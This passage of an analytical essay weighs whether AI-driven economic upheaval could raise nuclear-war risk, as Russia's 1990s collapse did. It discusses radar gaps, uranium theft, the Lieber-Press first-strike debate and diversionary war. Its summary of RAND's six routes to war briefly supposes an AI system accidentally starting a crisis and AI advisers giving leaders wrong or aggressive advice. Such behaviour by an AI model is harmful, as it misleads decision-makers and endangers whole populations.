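Russia's warning system also had gaps. Some Soviet-built radars were now in foreign countries, and Latvia closed the one on its territory in 1998. On 25 January 1995, Russian radar operators detected a large rocket rising from Norway and thought it might be a missile from an American submarine. Scientists had launched the rocket to study the northern lights. The alarm reached Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Specialists disagree about how seriously he and his officers took the alarm.

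Poverty explains little of the 1995 Norwegian rocket alarm, although people often cite the alarm as a result of Russia's decline. The radar worked, and Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier. The message never reached the radar crews, a failure that could also happen in a rich country.

The theft of nuclear material had a clearer economic cause. In 1992 Leonid Smirnov, an engineer at a nuclear plant in Podolsk, near Moscow, smuggled out about 1.5 kg of highly enriched uranium, a little at a time. He later said he did it because inflation had reduced the value of his pay. One employee had taken about 6% of the 25 kg that the International Atomic Energy Agency treats as enough for a bomb. The theft fits Fearon's list of dangers better than Aschenbrenner's, because it did not weaken Russia's ability to retaliate but could have helped someone whom the threat of retaliation would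 not deter.

Russia also relied more on its nuclear weapons as its other forces decayed. In 1993 it dropped the Soviet promise never to use them first. A country that can't afford a strong army may threaten nuclear war earlier in a conflict, so economic decline can raise nuclear risk even if every warhead stays safe.

American aid reduced some of these dangers. In 1991 Congress created a programme, named after Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, to help secure and dismantle Soviet weapons, initially with up to $400 million. By the end of 1996 Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had given up the Soviet warheads on their territory. In 1994 the United States flew about 600 kg of highly enriched uranium out of Kazakhstan, enough for roughly two dozen bombs by the agency's standard.

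### Decline or disarmament

Not all of the shrinkage was a result of poverty. Podvig (2006), in *Speaking of nuclear primacy*, a response to Lieber and Press on his blog about Russian nuclear forces, points out that the United States was cutting its own forces almost as fast. His figures give these reductions between 1990 and 2006:

| | Russia (compared with the Soviet Union) | United States |
|---|---|---|
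| Intercontinental missiles | 58% | 50% |
| Bombers | 52% | 67% |
| Missile submarines | 80% | 58% |

Russia and the United States were both reducing excessively large arsenals. The Russian decline was much steeper than the American one only in submarines, and Podvig argued that patrols matter less to the Russian navy because its mission is different. Lieber and Press replied that a fleet in port is vulnerable whatever its mission.

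Podvig also thought that Russian forces were in better condition than they looked. A missile might be far past its planned service life, but engineers had set that life at only seven to ten years, and missiles still passed their tests after 25 years in silos. Russia's new Topol-M missile had failed only one of its 15 flight tests. Safranchuk (2006) reports Russian complaints that the decline had been exaggerated, and adds that conservatives such as the retired general Leonid Ivashov also dismissed the idea of American primacy.

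### Lieber and Press's first strike

In *The End of MAD?*, Lieber and Press (2006) used a simple model of a nuclear exchange to ask whether Russia had become weak enough for the United States to disarm it. They concluded that the United States was on the verge of "nuclear primacy", the ability to destroy the long-range arsenals of Russia or China in a first strike. American weapons had improved, Russia's forces had eroded, and China was modernising very slowly.

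The modelled attack on Russia used 2,890 nuclear weapons against 799 targets. James Wirtz, one of three critics in *The Short Shadow of U.S. Primacy?* (Lantis, Sauer and colleagues, 2007), argues that the model's assumptions determined the outcome. The model assumed that Russia's submarines were in port, its bombers were on a few runways, its mobile missiles were in their garrisons, and its warning system gave leaders too little time to fire.

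Whether Russia was ever that exposed depended partly on its mobile missiles. Podvig cites evidence that up to a quarter of them were supposed to be in the field in peacetime, while Lieber and Press had heard from specialists that at times none were. Both claims could be true, and an attacker would care most about Russia's worst days. If no submarine was at sea on 62% of days (225 out of 365), all the mobile missiles were in garrison on one day in five, and the two were unrelated, they would coincide on about 12% of days. An attacker who could watch the ports and garrisons closely would have to wait about a week for such a day.

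The dispute over warning concerned a gap in Russia's radar coverage to the east. Lieber and Press had written that missiles from the Pacific might arrive through it almost undetected. Podvig replied that only certain flight paths avoided the radars, and that missiles on those paths couldn't reach every target. Lieber and Press answered that the United States could use stealth bombers and cruise missiles against targets in western Russia.

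Wirtz's most persuasive objection is that Russia's forces might be vulnerable in calm periods, when an American president would have no good reason to attack. In a crisis, the president might have a reason, but Russia would probably send its submarines to sea and disperse its launchers, and even a few of them would be enough to thwart an attack. Lieber and Press accepted that a surprise attack in peacetime was very unlikely and that an attack on an alerted force would probably fail.

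Wirtz also argues that even if the attack worked, the United States would have used up most of its long-range arsenal and would be weaker than China, France or Britain until it built more. Around 25 million Russians might be dead or injured. If the attack failed and Russia fired 100 large warheads at American cities, 25 to 66 million people would die, according to an estimate in an earlier study that Wirtz cites. Tom Sauer, another of the critics, thinks one warhead that was certain to survive would be enough to deter the attack. Jeffrey Lantis makes the same point as Fearon about North Korea's weapons programme and extends it to Iran's.

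In their reply, Lieber and Press pointed out that none of the three had disputed the model's result. Lieber and Press had not meant to predict an American attack. Blair and Yali (2006) note in their response that Lieber and Press expected growing American strength to make the world less secure. If Russia and China felt vulnerable, they would build more weapons and keep them on higher alert. In a crisis they might disperse their missiles for safety, and Washington might mistake this for preparation to attack.

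Press predicted on Podvig's blog that China would respond more vigorously than Russia. China's arsenal has since grown roughly five to eight times, from the 80 to 130 weapons that Sauer cited to the 620 that Kristensen and Korda estimate for 2026. The growth fits Press's prediction, though it could also have other causes, such as China's greater wealth.

Russia's vulnerability to a first strike was temporary. Rethink Priorities' *Would US and Russian nuclear forces survive a first strike?* later estimated that between about 450 and 1,240 Russian warheads would survive an American attack. The United States never used whatever opportunity it had while Russia was vulnerable, but it had little quarrel with Russia in those years, so the period isn't evidence of what a bitter rival would have done.

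### War as a distraction

Economic trouble could also give a government a reason to start a diversionary war, a conflict abroad meant to distract people from problems at home. The usual example is Argentina, whose military government invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982 during an economic crisis.

The evidence is mixed. In *The Limits of Diversion* (2010), Taylor Fravel found little support for the theory in two cases that should suit it well, Argentina's invasion of the Falklands and Turkey's invasion of Cyprus in 1974. In an earlier study, he found that Chinese governments facing unrest at home were more willing to compromise in border disputes, because they wanted their neighbours' cooperation. In *Peace through Insecurity* (2003), Giacomo Chiozza and Hein Goemans found that leaders in greater danger of losing power were less likely to start international crises.

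A leader who wanted a distraction would look for an easy victory, so a nuclear-armed rival would be a very bad choice. Russia's behaviour fits this. In 1994, Yeltsin's struggling government started a war against Chechnya, a small breakaway region inside Russia, and even that went badly and made him less popular. The greater danger is that a government might start a conflict with a weak country and unintentionally draw in a nuclear power.

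### Weaker trade and unrest at home

AI could reduce trade if automated factories let rich countries make at home what they now buy from countries with cheaper labour. Trade gives governments something to lose in a war, but it doesn't guarantee peace, since Britain and Germany were major trading partners before they went to war in 1914. Dale Copeland argues in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015) that expectations about future trade matter more than current trade. A country that depends on imports and expects to lose them may fight to secure them, as Japan did after the United States cut off its oil in 1941.

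If a country's trade had already disappeared, it would still lose almost as much in a nuclear war, but a limited clash could become more tempting. Suppose a government expects to lose 5 units of trade in a limited clash, with a 5% chance that the clash grows into a nuclear war in which it would lose another 100 units. Its expected loss is 10 units. If the trade is already gone, the expected loss is only 5, and the government may take a risk it would once have refused. However, almost every country building AI needs chips from a few suppliers, so AI could increase some kinds of dependence while reducing others.

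Unrest inside a nuclear state is a more direct danger because it can break the chain of command. In August 1991, amid the Soviet Union's economic and political crisis, a group of officials tried to seize power. They held Mikhail Gorbachev at his holiday home in Crimea for three days and cut him off from his nuclear briefcase. During that time, a foreign government could not have been sure who controlled the Soviet arsenal. Such confusion could make retaliation less certain, but it could also make an unauthorised launch or a theft more likely, and an attacker could not tell in advance which would happen.

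### Six routes to war

In an article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Zachary Burdette, Karl Mueller, Jim Mitre and Lily Hoak assess these dangers alongside others. RAND summarises the six routes to war in *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't*:

- AI gives a state an advantage that makes aggression look worthwhile.
- A state attacks because it fears that a rival is about to gain such an advantage.
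- AI reduces the human and material costs of war, so leaders hesitate less.
- Economic and social upheaval leads a government to direct public anger abroad.
- An AI system starts or worsens a crisis by accident.
- AI advisers give leaders wrong or overly aggressive advice.

Burdette and his colleagues think none of these is likely to trigger a major war directly. Leaders usually try to manage crises, and nuclear deterrence discourages aggression. Institutions, human oversight and crisis-management arrangements reduce the risk further.

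Nuclear deterrence is a good answer to the worry that economic upheaval could lead to war, because even an unpopular government doesn't want its cities destroyed. It is a weaker answer to the worry about a sudden military advantage, since that advantage might be the ability to escape retaliation. Russia's experience in the 1990s suggests that upheaval can damage the forces and chain of command on which deterrence depends. That damage wouldn't start a war directly, but it could make one of the other five routes to war more dangerous.

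### Where the Russian comparison fails

Russia's output collapsed, whereas AI should raise the world's output. A government could therefore become richer even while many of its citizens lost their jobs. Suppose wages make up 60% of a country's income and profits 40%, and the government taxes wages at 30% and profits at 15%. It collects 24% of national income. If AI cuts wages to 30% of income and raises profits to 70%, the government collects only 19.5%. But it would still have more money than before if the economy had grown by more than 23%. That government could pay its submarine crews on time even if its unemployed citizens were angry.

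The outcome is very different for a country that loses the jobs but doesn't own the AI. If its output stays the same and the lost wages go to foreign AI companies, its government collects 15% of output instead of 24%. Its revenue falls by more than a third, close to the fall in Russia's output in the 1990s. The government could tax the foreign companies, though they might have more bargaining power than it does.

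The United States and China, which have most of the leading AI companies, are therefore less likely than other nuclear states to repeat Russia's experience. Pakistan seems more vulnerable because it has a weak economy, a history of military coups and a nuclear-armed rival next door. A comparison of American and Chinese power might not reflect an economic shock there.

Besides losing income, the Soviet Union broke apart, which left radars, warheads and test sites in different countries, and its planned economy stopped working before markets had replaced it. AI wouldn't necessarily cause either kind of collapse. Poverty also doesn't always weaken a nuclear programme, since North Korea went through a famine in the 1990s and still built a bomb.

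The comparison is also too optimistic because a government that had just lost an AI race would have strong reasons to keep the winner's inspectors away from its warheads. Russia accepted American help because the two countries had stopped treating each other as enemies, and it let the original agreement expire in 2013, when relations were worse and its economy had recovered. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* warns that national pride can make leaders unwilling to give up any independence, even when they need to cooperate.
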